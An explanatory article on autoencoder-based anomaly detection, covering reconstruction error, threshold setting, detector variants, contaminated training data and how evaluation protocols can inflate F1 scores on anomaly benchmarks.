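# Autoencoder-based anomaly and adversarial-input detection: what reconstruction error can and cannot reveal

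## What is an autoencoder, and why would its errors point to an anomaly?

Anomaly detection is the search for inputs that do not belong with the rest, such as a fraudulent payment or the vibration of a motor that is about to fail. Engineers often do this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. They train it on normal data and then treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that something is wrong with the input. The method is appealing largely because it needs no examples of anomalies. An autoencoder needs only recordings of healthy engines, whereas a classifier that separates healthy engines from failing ones also needs recordings of failures, which are scarce and may not resemble the next failure.

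### The parts and the score

An anomaly is an input that does not come from the process that produced the normal data, whether or not it is rare or looks odd. A customer who buys one grand piano in his life makes a rare but legitimate payment, while a thief's purchase of petrol with a stolen card is an anomaly even though it looks like thousands of other payments. A detector has access only to the input, so anything it measures is a proxy for the input's origin.

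An autoencoder has two halves, an encoder g and a decoder f. The encoder turns an input x, made of n numbers, into a shorter list of q numbers, h = g(x), called the latent code. The decoder turns the code back into n numbers, x̂ = f(h). Training adjusts the weights of both halves together to make x̂ as close to x as possible, on average, over the training data. The data needs no labels, because each input is its own target. If q were as large as n, the network could copy every input equally well, which would make it useless as a detector. Designers therefore usually make the layer that holds the code, called the bottleneck, much narrower than the input.

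An autoencoder's code can be much smaller than its input. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) shows this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose images are 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers each. An autoencoder with a 16-number code returns digits that are imperfect but almost always legible, and one with a 64-number code does much better. With 8 numbers, the autoencoder starts to make mistakes, such as returning a 4 as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3.

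The reconstruction error is the distance between an input and its copy. The usual choice is the mean squared error, which for one input with n features is

MSE(x) = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

(The same name also covers the average over a whole dataset, which is what training minimises, and some authors do not divide by n. Error values from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match.)

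Someone has to choose a threshold for the reconstruction error, and the detector flags every input whose error exceeds it. The threshold is specific to the trained network. Michelucci warns that a different architecture may well give different errors and therefore a different set of outliers.

To demonstrate the procedure, he trained an autoencoder with a 64-number code on 60,000 images of digits, added one picture of a shoe to 10,000 new digit images, and computed the error of all 10,001. The shoe had the largest error, 0.062, and the next largest was 0.022, so any threshold between those values catches only the shoe. This is an easy test, because the only anomaly looks nothing like a digit. The image with the second-largest error is a real digit, drawn so badly that it could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. It came from the same source as the other digits, so by origin it is not an anomaly. But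 it would be the first false alarm if someone lowered the threshold to catch subtler anomalies.

### The inference

Why should the shoe come out badly at all? The reasoning behind these detectors rests on three premises:

1. Normal data lie near a surface that has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. Researchers call this surface the data manifold.
2. Training teaches the network that surface and nothing else.
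3. Anomalies lie off the surface.

If all of this holds, the network can only produce outputs on or near the surface. The error in its copy therefore roughly measures how far the input is from the surface, so it is small for normal inputs, which lie close by, and large for anomalies.

The claim about normal data is plausible for digits. Someone who picked 784 grey values at random would almost always get static rather than a digit. Real digits vary in comparatively few ways, such as slant, stroke width and the size of a loop. Most of them can be redrawn from just 16 numbers, which is decent evidence that the surface exists and has few dimensions. The same assumption needs separate evidence for other kinds of data.

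It is less certain that the network learns to copy only normal data. The training loss measures how well it copies normal data and has no term for any other input, so training never penalises the network for also being able to copy a shoe. We may expect the network to fail on shoes, but training did not constrain its behaviour on them.

Whether anomalies lie off the surface depends on how they differ from normal data, whichever network is used. The thief's petrol purchase lies among the honest ones, however well the autoencoder has learned them.

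If normal data do not lie on a surface that the network can learn, their reconstruction errors rise and the detector raises false alarms. If the network can also copy inputs that lie off the surface, or if anomalies lie on it, the detector misses anomalies, which is harder to notice because no alarm goes off.

### A detector small enough to work by hand

Suppose an input is a pair of readings from two thermometers in the same room. In normal operation they agree, apart from a little noise, so normal data lie along the line x₁ = x₂. The surface is a line in a plane, so a one-number code can describe a position on it.

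The encoder computes the average of the two inputs, h = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the decoder outputs the copy (h, h). The detector therefore replaces each point with the nearest point on the line x₁ = x₂.

For the input (1.1, 0.9), the average is 1 and the copy is (1, 1). The differences are 0.1 and −0.1, and both squares are 0.01, so the mean squared error is 0.01. The input (2, 0) has the same average and the same copy, but the differences are 1 and −1, so the mean squared error is 1. A threshold between these two errors, such as 0.1, passes the first pair of readings and flags the second.

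Both inputs have the same latent code, so the code alone could not distinguish them. If the room's temperature normally ranges from 0 to 2, each reading in the pair (2, 0) is normal on its own, but the combination is not. An alarm that checked each thermometer against its own permitted range would miss the anomaly. The method is attractive mainly because it can detect such a broken relation between features. The error in the example simplifies to ((x₁ − x₂)/2)², which depends only on the difference between the two readings, so it is zero whenever they are equal, however extreme they are.

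The projection onto a line is the kind of solution a linear autoencoder reaches, as Baldi and Hornik proved in their 1989 paper *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*. In a linear autoencoder, each unit outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs. With p units in the bottleneck and squared error as the loss, the best possible network projects every input onto the flat subspace spanned by the p directions in which the training data vary most. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, which are what principal component analysis finds. Every other point where the slope of the loss is zero is a saddle, so the loss has no local minima worse than the best solution.

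Different weights can produce the same output. For example, the encoder could double the code and the decoder halve it, so the numbers in a latent code have no fixed scale. The output and the error are still unique, and for an input outside the training set, the error measures the distance from the input to the subspace. In the thermometer example, the point (2, 0) lies at a squared distance of 2 from the line, and dividing by the two features gives an error of 1.

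So in the linear case we know precisely what the network has learned. But most autoencoders used as detectors are non-linear, because surfaces such as that of the digits are curved. Baldi and Hornik thought a rigorous extension to non-linear units would be more difficult, and their distance formula does not apply to them. We have to find out by experiment what a non-linear autoencoder does with an unfamiliar input.

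### Where the idea came from

The oldest ingredient is principal component analysis, which Harold Hotelling described in 1933. Michelucci traces the autoencoder itself to work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986, and by the end of that decade researchers were using it, under the name "auto-association", to compress images. Its use for detection came in the 1990s. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (1995), Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck trained an autoencoder only on positive instances of a concept, then used how well it copied a new instance to decide whether that instance belonged. They based their system, HIPPO, on a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning and memory, and compared it with a decision-tree program and ordinary neural classifiers. Petsche and co-authors reported in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*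 (1995) that in laboratory tests the error was small on healthy motors and larger on a faulty one; they were already trying out a monitoring system at three industrial and commercial sites. *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks* (2002), by Hawkins, He and colleagues, made an important change to what went into the training data, though the team was mistaken in believing that it was the first to propose such a network for finding outliers, as Japkowicz and colleagues had done so earlier.

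### Clean and contaminated training

In clean training, the network learns from normal data only. Japkowicz and colleagues trained on instances they knew to be positive, and Michelucci trained on digits with no shoes among them. Hawkins and colleagues used contaminated training, in which the data contain some unmarked anomalies. The distinction matters in practice because clean training requires someone to certify that the engine was healthy or that no intruder was on the network during the recording.

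If the training data contains anomalies, training puts some pressure on the network to reconstruct them too. They can still produce larger errors if they are rare, because training minimises the average error. Common patterns dominate that average, so a network with a narrow bottleneck will tend to use its limited capacity on them. Michelucci calls it an essential assumption that outliers make up so small a part of the dataset that they hardly influence what the network learns. Fraudulent card payments, which he puts at about 0.1% of transactions, would meet this condition.

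A dataset's contamination rate is the share of its records that are anomalies, and in experiments the researchers often set it. Hawkins and colleagues used network connection records from the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. Of the original 4,898,431 records, 80.1% were attacks, far too many to count as outliers. Following earlier work, the group kept only connections with a successful login, which left 703,066 records, 0.48% of them attacks. They then trained a separate neural network for each of five types of service. They sampled from the larger groups but used all of the smaller ones, which raised the overall attack rate in the training sets to 2.1%. The rate for individual services ranged from 0.1% to 7.7%.

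They set no threshold and instead ranked the records by error. The best result was on web traffic, where the top 1% of the ranking contained all 2,211 intrusions. That is impressive for a network trained without labels, but the top 1% was about 5,670 records, so roughly three in five were ordinary connections. In a second test, on breast-tumour records, they removed most of the malignant cases so that the remaining 39, out of 483 records, could serve as outliers. The 40 records with the largest errors included 30 of the 39, but the last one ranked 112th.

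In the web-traffic result, the networks' bottleneck had three units with four possible levels each, which allows only 64 latent codes. Of the 2,211 intrusions, 2,202 shared a single code, and only 31 normal records had the same one. The code separated intrusions from normal traffic far more cleanly than the error did, although without labels nobody could have told which code was suspicious. The intrusions formed a tight cluster of near-identical events, which a network could learn to copy if the training data held enough of them.

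### Inputs altered on purpose

Some anomalies are deliberate. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. For instance, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too faint for a person to notice can make the classifier assign it to the wrong category. The altered photograph does not come from the process that produced the ordinary ones, so it counts as an anomaly, and the same detector might catch it. The defender trains an autoencoder on unaltered inputs and places it in front of the classifier. This works only if the alteration pushes the input far enough off the surface of normal data to show in the reconstruction error.

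How useful such a detector is depends on what the attacker knows about it. An oblivious attacker does not know the detector exists and tries only to fool the classifier. A grey-box attacker knows the detector's design (that it is an autoencoder, how many layers it has, how it computes the score) but not its parameters, the weights learned in training. A white-box attacker knows both, so they can calculate the error of any input before sending it and adjust the input until the error falls below the threshold. Grey-box and white-box attackers can mount an adaptive attack, which is one designed against the specific defence in place.

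The term "black-box" is used inconsistently. In most of the security literature, it describes an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier and can only send it inputs and observe the outputs. Some papers on detection use it for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the defence. This attacker may not be trying to evade the detector, which makes him a much easier opponent than the term implies. A claim that a detector withstands "black-box attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the attacker knew about the detector.

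## How is a deep autoencoder trained and turned into a detector?

A deep autoencoder has several layers on each side of the bottleneck. Turning one into a detector takes a series of choices, usually made without any anomalies to test them on, so a bad choice can go unnoticed until the detector misses an anomaly.

### Preparing the data

The builder first splits the normal data into a training set and a held-out set that the network never trains on. The builder uses errors on the held-out set to decide when to stop training and, later, to set the threshold. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, trained on 70% of the normal records in their tabular and sensor data and tested on the other 30% together with all the anomalies. Without held-out data, the threshold has to come from the training errors, which are usually smaller than the errors on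 new normal inputs because the weights were fitted to the training records. The threshold then ends up too low, and the detector raises false alarms.

Shuffling can hide this problem. If a sensor records once a second, neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training records into the held-out part. Training on January to March and holding out April is a more realistic test.

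The features also need a common scale. Suppose one feature of a network connection is the number of bytes sent, typically 10,000, and another is the number of failed logins. A 1% error in the bytes is 100 bytes, which adds 10,000 to the squared error, while missing three failed logins adds only 9, so the logins would have almost no effect on training. Common remedies are min-max scaling, which maps each feature's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1, and standardising, which gives each feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

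Either way, the scaling constants should come from the training data alone, as in Yong and Brintrup's experiments. If the builder includes an anomalous transfer of 10 million bytes when computing the range, every ordinary connection falls in the lowest thousandth of the scale and the feature becomes useless.

The scaling must also suit the output layer. Michelucci points out that a sigmoid output can only take values between 0 and 1, and a ReLU output is never negative. With a sigmoid, a temperature that scales to 1.3 will produce an error of at least 0.3, whatever the network has learned. This error is useful if readings beyond the training range are faults, but it causes false alarms if this summer is only hotter than the last one.

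### How wide should the bottleneck be?

The encoder's layers usually narrow towards the code, and the decoder mirrors them. For images, designers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Choosing the width of the code is harder than choosing the layers.

If the code is too narrow, the network reconstructs even normal inputs badly. The builder sets the threshold from the errors on normal inputs, so the threshold rises with those errors. The detector then misses anomalies, whose errors no longer stand out, rather than raising more false alarms. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) make this argument against simply shrinking the network in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*.

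If the code is too wide, the network may copy every input. With a two-number code, for example, the thermometer detector could return the faulty pair (2, 0) exactly.

Many authors have assumed that the same happens in deep networks. Yong and Brintrup tested the assumption with codes from a tenth of the input's size to ten times its size. They also added skip connections, which carry the output of an encoder layer straight to the decoder without passing through the code. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are their averages for an ordinary autoencoder:

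| Normal data and anomalies | Narrow code | Wide code | Narrow code, skips | Wide code, skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects; house numbers | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| Clothing; handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.912 | 0.858 |
| Eight tabular datasets | 0.819 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.848 |
| Hydraulic test rig; worn parts | 0.879 | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.908 |
| Forging process; defective parts | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.819 |

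None of these networks learned to copy every input perfectly. If one had, its AUC would have dropped to 0.5. We can learn little from the image results about wide codes on their own, because the layer just before the code had only 100 units, against 3,072 numbers in a colour photograph. Widening the code therefore still left a bottleneck. The tabular networks are a fairer test because the layers around the code had four times as many units as the input. In those networks, the wide code did slightly better than the narrow one.

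A wide code does not by itself ruin a non-linear detector. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the non-linearity and the training procedure keep the network from copying perfectly, though they concede that they have no proof. In their results, skip connections raised the AUC by 0.13 on photographs but lowered it by 0.07 on clothing, so they do not always help. Normal data alone cannot be used to choose the code's width, since a wider code nearly always copies them better. A reasonable compromise is to widen the code until the held-out error stops falling by much.

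### Training, and when to stop

Training begins with random weights. The network reconstructs a batch of inputs (256 at a time in Michelucci's digit experiments), and the software computes the loss and its derivative with respect to every weight. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Michelucci trained for 30 epochs, or passes through all the training data. Errors on normal data stay high if the steps are too large, which makes the loss fluctuate, or too small, which leaves the network undertrained.

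The loss is usually the mean squared error. For features between 0 and 1, binary cross-entropy is an alternative. For one feature it is

−[x log x̂ + (1 − x) log(1 − x̂)]

Cross-entropy is also smallest when the copy is exact, but its minimum depends on the pixel value x. For a perfectly copied pixel, it is 0 if the pixel is black (x = 0) and 0.69 if it is mid-grey (x = 0.5). As an anomaly score, cross-entropy would therefore rate grey pictures as more anomalous than black-and-white ones even if the network copied both perfectly. Michelucci trained his digit networks with cross-entropy but used the squared error to find the shoe.

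With clean data, the builder can monitor the error on held-out inputs and stop training when it no longer falls. A network stopped much earlier copies normal inputs poorly, while one trained much longer can fit peculiarities of the training records that new records do not share. However, the held-out error does not show whether the network is also getting better at copying anomalies.

Since different networks can flag different inputs, Michelucci suggests training several and averaging their errors for each input.

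### Setting the threshold

Next, the builder runs the held-out normal data through the finished network and sorts the errors. With 1,000 held-out inputs, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors leaves about ten inputs above it. If future normal data resemble these, about 1% will raise an alarm. A system that scores 100,000 inputs a day would then produce about 1,000 false alarms daily.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the reconstruction errors on normal data fixes the false alarm rate, but not the share of anomalies the detector catches. The 90th percentile, for example, flags one normal input in ten by design. Using the largest normal error is worse, because a single odd record then determines the threshold. Beggel and colleagues list the maximum and the 90th percentile of the training errors as typical choices and consider the percentile more robust.

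Unmarked anomalies in the held-out data push the threshold up. If 20 of the 1,000 inputs are anomalies and have the 20 largest errors, the 99th percentile falls in the middle of them, and half would pass as normal. (Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on labelled test data, which an operator does not have.)

### From many errors to one score

So far the score has been the mean squared error over all features. Suppose a machine has 100 sensors and the network is usually off by 0.2 on each. Every squared error is then 0.04, and so is the mean. The scores of normal inputs vary a little, so the builder sets the threshold at 0.06.

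Now one valve sticks, and the error on its sensor rises to 1, five times the usual size. The other 99 are unchanged. The new score is

(99 × 0.04 + 1) / 100 = 0.0496

The detector does not raise an alarm, because the error on that sensor would have to exceed 1.4, seven times the usual size, for the mean to cross the threshold.

Using the largest squared error instead of the mean would expose the valve, because the largest error jumps from 0.04 to 1. But if each of the 100 sensors exceeds its own limit on 1% of normal inputs, independently of the others, about 63% of normal inputs will exceed at least one limit. The builder must therefore set the threshold using the largest error from each normal input, which makes it higher than any single sensor would need.

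Some features are also harder to reconstruct than others. Suppose the network usually misses a temperature by 0.01 and a vibration reading by 0.5. A temperature error of 0.1 is ten times the usual error, but its square is only 0.01, while the vibration's usual squared error is 0.25. Dividing each squared error by that feature's average squared error on held-out normal data corrects this, so the temperature scores 100 and the vibration 1. The divisor needs a minimum value, or a feature that hardly changed during training could dominate the total score when it moves slightly.

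The same problem arises between inputs. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and found that an error of 0.06 was high for a 1 but low for a 2. A single threshold will therefore tend to miss odd 1s and flag ordinary 2s. Their method finds the training inputs whose latent codes are closest to the new input's code, then subtracts the median error of these neighbours from the new input's error. The full score also accounts for how sparsely the training codes lie around the new one. An error of 0.1 would be suspicious if the neighbours' errors average 0.02, but normal if they average 0.06.

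In an image, the features are pixels, and a defect covers a connected group of them. Suppose a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has a scratch inside a 16 by 16 square, and the squared error is 0.25 in the square and 0.01 elsewhere. The mean error over the picture is 0.0109, against 0.01 for a flawless one. If the builder instead divides the picture into 16 by 16 patches, averages the error within each and keeps the largest average, the score is 0.25 when the square lines up with a patch. It drops to about 0.07 when the square is split evenly among four patches, so overlapping patches are safer. The patches should be about as large as the defects, because very small patches are sensitive to noise in single pixels and very large ones average the defect's error with that of many normal pixels.

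The builder can also skip the averaging and display each pixel's squared error as an image. This error map shows where the defect is. *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data* (2019) counts this as an advantage of reconstruction over classical methods, which typically give only one result for the whole image. Error maps can mislead because autoencoders tend to blur images, which produces large errors along every sharp edge, even on a part with no defect.

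### Three variants and their losses

A *denoising autoencoder* receives a damaged input and has to return the undamaged one. If x is the original and x′ = x + noise, its loss is the squared distance

‖x − f(g(x′))‖²

Copying the input no longer works, because the copy would include the noise and the average loss per feature would equal the noise variance. To do better, the network has to use what normal data look like and move the noisy input back towards them. The hope is that it will also move an anomaly towards normal data at detection time, which would widen the gap between the input and its reconstruction. The noise should be strong enough to matter but weak enough that the original remains recognisable, since otherwise the network learns to return a blurred average.

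A *variational autoencoder* replaces the single code with a probability distribution. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the code, and the program draws a random code z from that distribution. The decoder then outputs a distribution over possible inputs. The loss is

−E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard normal, and E is the average over codes drawn from q. The first term is small when the decoder gives the original input a high probability. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the reference and is zero when they match. This second term stops the network from mapping each training input to its own isolated region of the code space.

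An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed a score to go with it. They draw several codes for an input, let the decoder turn each into a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for every feature, and work out how probable the actual input is under those values. They flag inputs whose average is *low*. For normally distributed features, the log probability for one code is

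−½ Σⱼ [(xⱼ − μⱼ)²/σⱼ² + log(2πσⱼ²)]

The first part is the squared error divided by the decoder's variance, so the network itself standardises the error separately for each input. An error of 1 adds 0.25 to the sum where the decoder's standard deviation is 2, and 100 where it is 0.1.

An and Cho also argue that thresholds become more objective, because a probability of 1% means the same for any data. That is arguable for binary features, but for continuous features the formula gives a probability density, which can exceed 1 and changes with the units and the number of features. The builder still needs to set the threshold from a percentile of held-out scores.

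They report that their score beat ordinary autoencoders and principal component analysis. Variational autoencoders have done less well without the new score. Schneider, Antensteiner and colleagues, in *Autoencoders* (2022), gave plain and variational networks the same encoder and decoder layers and scored both by squared error. When the digit 1 was normal, both separated it almost perfectly from the other digits. When photographs of dogs were normal, the plain network did better on seven of the nine other classes, but its AUC was still low, from 0.54 for ships to 0.77 for cars. The reconstructions were blurry and reproduced mainly colour, so trucks were easier than frogs to tell from dogs.

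The *robust autoencoder* is for training data that nobody has cleaned. Zhou and Paffenroth, in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders* (2017), split the data matrix X, with one row per input, into a part L that the network should copy and a remainder S. They minimise

‖L − f(g(L))‖ + λ‖S‖, with X = L + S

where the norm on S favours remainders that are mostly zero. Training alternates between the two parts:

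1. Start with S = 0 and train the autoencoder on L = X − S.
2. Replace L with the network's copies and set S to what is left, X − L.
3. Shrink S, then return to the first step.

To find whole anomalous inputs, the third step works on S row by row. If a row's length is at most λ, the step sets the row to zero, and the corresponding input goes back into training intact. If the row is longer, the step shortens it by λ and leaves what remains of it out of the next round of training. Inputs whose rows are nonzero at the end are treated as anomalies. Nearly every input is marked as anomalous if λ is small, and none are if it is very large.

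Zhou and Paffenroth tested this on 4,859 images of the digit 4 mixed with 265 images of other digits. The method had an F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for an isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies) and recall (the share of anomalies flagged). Both scores are optimistic because the researchers used the labels to pick the best setting for each method. The comparison also didn't include an ordinary autoencoder, so we can't tell from it how much of the 0.64 comes from splitting the data.

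### When the training data contain anomalies

An ordinary autoencoder has no separate component for anomalies, so training on contaminated data pushes it to reconstruct them too. Merrill and Eskandarian (2020), in *Modified Autoencoder Training and Scoring for Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, call the assumption that anomalies have larger reconstruction errors "unreliable" when the training data are unlabelled.

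Beggel and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on handwritten digits, of which 95% were 0s (the normal class) and 5% were 2s. After 100 or 1,000 epochs, the network reconstructed 0s better than 2s, though it was not yet accurate on 0s. It needed more than 4,000 epochs to converge, and by then it reconstructed both equally well.

Their explanation is that inputs with larger errors have more influence on the weights during gradient descent. If the training set has 950 images of 0 and 50 of 2, all with an error of 0.3, the errors add up to 285 for the 0s and 15 for the 2s, so the network mostly learns to copy 0s. Once the error has dropped to 0.01 on each 0 but only to 0.25 on each 2, the totals are 9.5 and 12.5, and the few anomalies have more influence than the normal digits. Stopping training before this point avoids the problem, but the network then copies normal digits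 less accurately.

The detection results are harder to interpret. Beggel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal inputs passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The plain autoencoder scored 0.69 with 1% of 2s in the training data and 0.68 with 0.1%, or about six images. It scored the same on digits that were absent from training. If the main problem were that the autoencoder had learned the anomalies, removing nearly all of them should have helped. The threshold may be part of the reason it didn't. They set it from the training errors, which keep shrinking over thousands of epochs, while errors on new 0s may not. Testing the same network trained on 0s alone would have settled the question, but they do not report that test. The training curves still show that an autoencoder can learn to copy a 5% minority.

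Several remedies try to keep suspected anomalies from influencing the weights. Merrill's thesis, *Modified Kernel Principal Component Analysis and Autoencoder Approaches to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2020), describes a percentile loss meant to keep anomalous examples out of the weight updates. It also describes a score that sums each input's errors over all of training, which makes the stopping point less critical. *RoCA* (2025), a paper on time series, sorts existing methods into three approaches: letting some training data fall outside the boundary of normality, dropping suspicious inputs and retraining, and latent outlier exposure, which uses suspected anomalies as examples of abnormal data. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) treats a method of the third type, by Qiu and colleagues, as the state of the art, ahead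 of Zhou and Paffenroth's robust autoencoder.

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that training data is still commonly assumed to be clean, often wrongly. To clean the data before training the actual detector, they train a preliminary autoencoder for a few epochs, record how closely each reconstruction matches its input during that time, and delete the inputs whose records lie in sparsely populated regions. This needs no estimate of the contamination rate, and they report an average gain of 11.2% in F1 over eight models and ten datasets. The method may also delete rare but legitimate inputs, and it could miss a large batch of near-identical attacks, like the one in Hawkins and colleagues' web traffic, because their records might not lie in a sparse region.

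Contamination also affects which detector to choose. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), an autoencoder built for sequences had the best F1 score after clean training, 0.88, while principal component analysis reached about 0.81. The ranking changed substantially when the training data contained anomalies, and principal component analysis was among the methods whose scores changed much less. An operator who cannot be sure the training data is clean may do better with the simpler method.

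## How is an F1 score on an anomaly benchmark computed, and what can raise it?

F1 depends on how many anomalies the test set contains as well as on the detector. If an autoencoder scores 0.88 and principal component analysis scores 0.81 on the same test set, a reader can learn much more from comparing the two than from the 0.88 alone or from comparing it with a score in another paper.

### The four counts

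Once a detector has a threshold, every test input falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are anomalies that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are anomalies that it passes. False positives (FP) are normal inputs that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are normal inputs that it passes. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

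false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A detector with a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.9 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.5. The formula does not include true negatives.

Average precision and AUC need no threshold because they depend only on how the detector ranks the inputs. To compute average precision, we go down the ranking from the highest anomaly score, record the precision each time we reach an anomaly, and average these values. Other names for it are AVPR, AUCPR and AUPRC, after the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. It equals the chance that a random anomaly ranks above a random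 normal input.

Suppose a detector ranks ten inputs, and the two anomalies come first and fourth. The precision is 1/1 at the first anomaly and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. The first anomaly outranks all eight normal inputs and the second outranks six of them, which gives an AUC of 14/16, or 0.875.

If we replace each normal input with ten that have the same score, the AUC is still 0.875, because each anomaly outranks the same share of the normal inputs. But 20 normal inputs now come before the second anomaly, so the precision there falls to 2/22 and the average precision to 0.55, even though the detector is as good as before.

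### The same detector with more anomalies

F1 behaves in the same way. Take a detector with recall r and false-alarm rate f, and a test set with N⁺ anomalies and N⁻ normal inputs. The detector catches rN⁺ anomalies and raises fN⁻ false alarms, so

precision = rN⁺ / (rN⁺ + fN⁻)

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f · N⁻/N⁺)

The last term in the denominator of F1 shrinks as the share of anomalies grows, so F1 rises even though r and f stay the same. The table shows this for a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, tested on 1,000 normal inputs and a varying number of anomalies:

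| Anomalies | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 160 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The last column is for a detector that flags every input. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the contamination rate a, so its F1 is 2a/(1 + a). This baseline is useful for judging a published score. For example, on a test set that is two-thirds anomalies, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.80.

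### One detector, four F1 scores

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, measured how much a researcher can gain from this effect without touching the detector. They compared two evaluation protocols. The theoretically unbiased one has four steps:

1. Split the whole dataset at random into a training part and a test set.
2. Remove the anomalies from the training part and train on the rest.
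3. Score the whole training part, including the removed anomalies, and choose the threshold that flags as many inputs as there are anomalies in it.
4. Apply this threshold to the test set.

This protocol uses the anomalies in the training part only to choose a threshold and then discards them, which is wasteful when anomalies are scarce. The other protocol moves them into the test set. The training part then has no anomalies left for choosing a threshold, so the researcher chooses it on the test set, again flagging as many inputs as there are anomalies, which requires the test labels.

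When a threshold chosen this way flags exactly as many inputs as there are anomalies, there is one missed anomaly for each false alarm. FP then equals FN, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. Fourure and colleagues consider it safe to infer from three equal values in a paper that the threshold was chosen this way.

Recycling also lets the researcher control the contamination rate, because all the anomalies go into the test set and the researcher chooses how many normal inputs to add. In the KDD Cup data, 19.7% of the records count as anomalies. With recycling, anomalies make up about 55% of the test set if it receives 20% of the normal records, and about 83% if it receives 5%.

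The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, with the default settings of a standard software library. It was not an autoencoder, so the results concern the metrics and do not tell us how well autoencoders work. But the metrics use only the scores and the labels, so the same inflation can happen with any detector. These are the averages over 100 runs:

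| Dataset and metric | Unbiased, 20% test | Recycling, 20% test | Recycling, 5% test | Recycling, 5% test, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup, F1 | 0.102 | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.971 |
| KDD Cup, average precision | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| KDD Cup, AUC | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Arrhythmia, F1 | 0.451 | 0.715 | 0.867 | 0.888 |
| Arrhythmia, AUC | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
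| Thyroid, F1 | 0.446 | 0.647 | 0.781 | 0.803 |
| Thyroid, AUC | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.929 |

For the last column, the researchers tried different thresholds on the test set and kept the one with the highest F1. That threshold is often lower than the one that flags as many inputs as there are anomalies.

On the KDD Cup data, F1 rose from 0.102 to 0.971 while the AUC barely changed. Flagging every sample as an anomaly, which takes no skill, would have scored an F1 of about 0.33 under the unbiased protocol, 0.71 with recycling and a 20% test set, and 0.91 with a 5% test set. The arrhythmia result is worse, because flagging every sample with a 5% test set scores about 0.87, the same as the detector.

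The gain from recycling is larger than in the earlier table because recall now rises along with precision. When the threshold depends on the number of anomalies in the test set, adding anomalies lowers the threshold, unless the detector already separates the two groups perfectly. With a lower threshold, the detector catches a larger share of the anomalies.

Most records in the KDD Cup dataset are attacks, so Fourure and colleagues followed a common convention and treated attacks as normal data and ordinary connections as anomalies. An F1 of 0.971 on this version measures how well a detector finds ordinary traffic among attacks, which is not what a security team needs.

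F1 also doesn't show which dataset is harder. KDD Cup has the lowest F1 of the three datasets under the unbiased protocol, but the highest with recycling and a 20% test set. By AUC, it is the hardest throughout. Fourure and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, placing the normal points in a round cloud and the anomalies near a circle around its centre. Anomalies are easier to separate from the cloud when the circle's radius is 2.5 than when it is 2.1, but the researchers could get a higher F1 on the harder version by adding more anomalies.

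### How common is this?

Fourure and colleagues found that some papers move the training anomalies into the test set and others do not, even on the same datasets, and that many do not explain how they split the data. They cite DAGMM, an autoencoder combined with a mixture model, under both practices. The original DAGMM code was not published, and many researchers use an unofficial version. Some papers copy scores from papers that used a different protocol and draw conclusions from the comparison.

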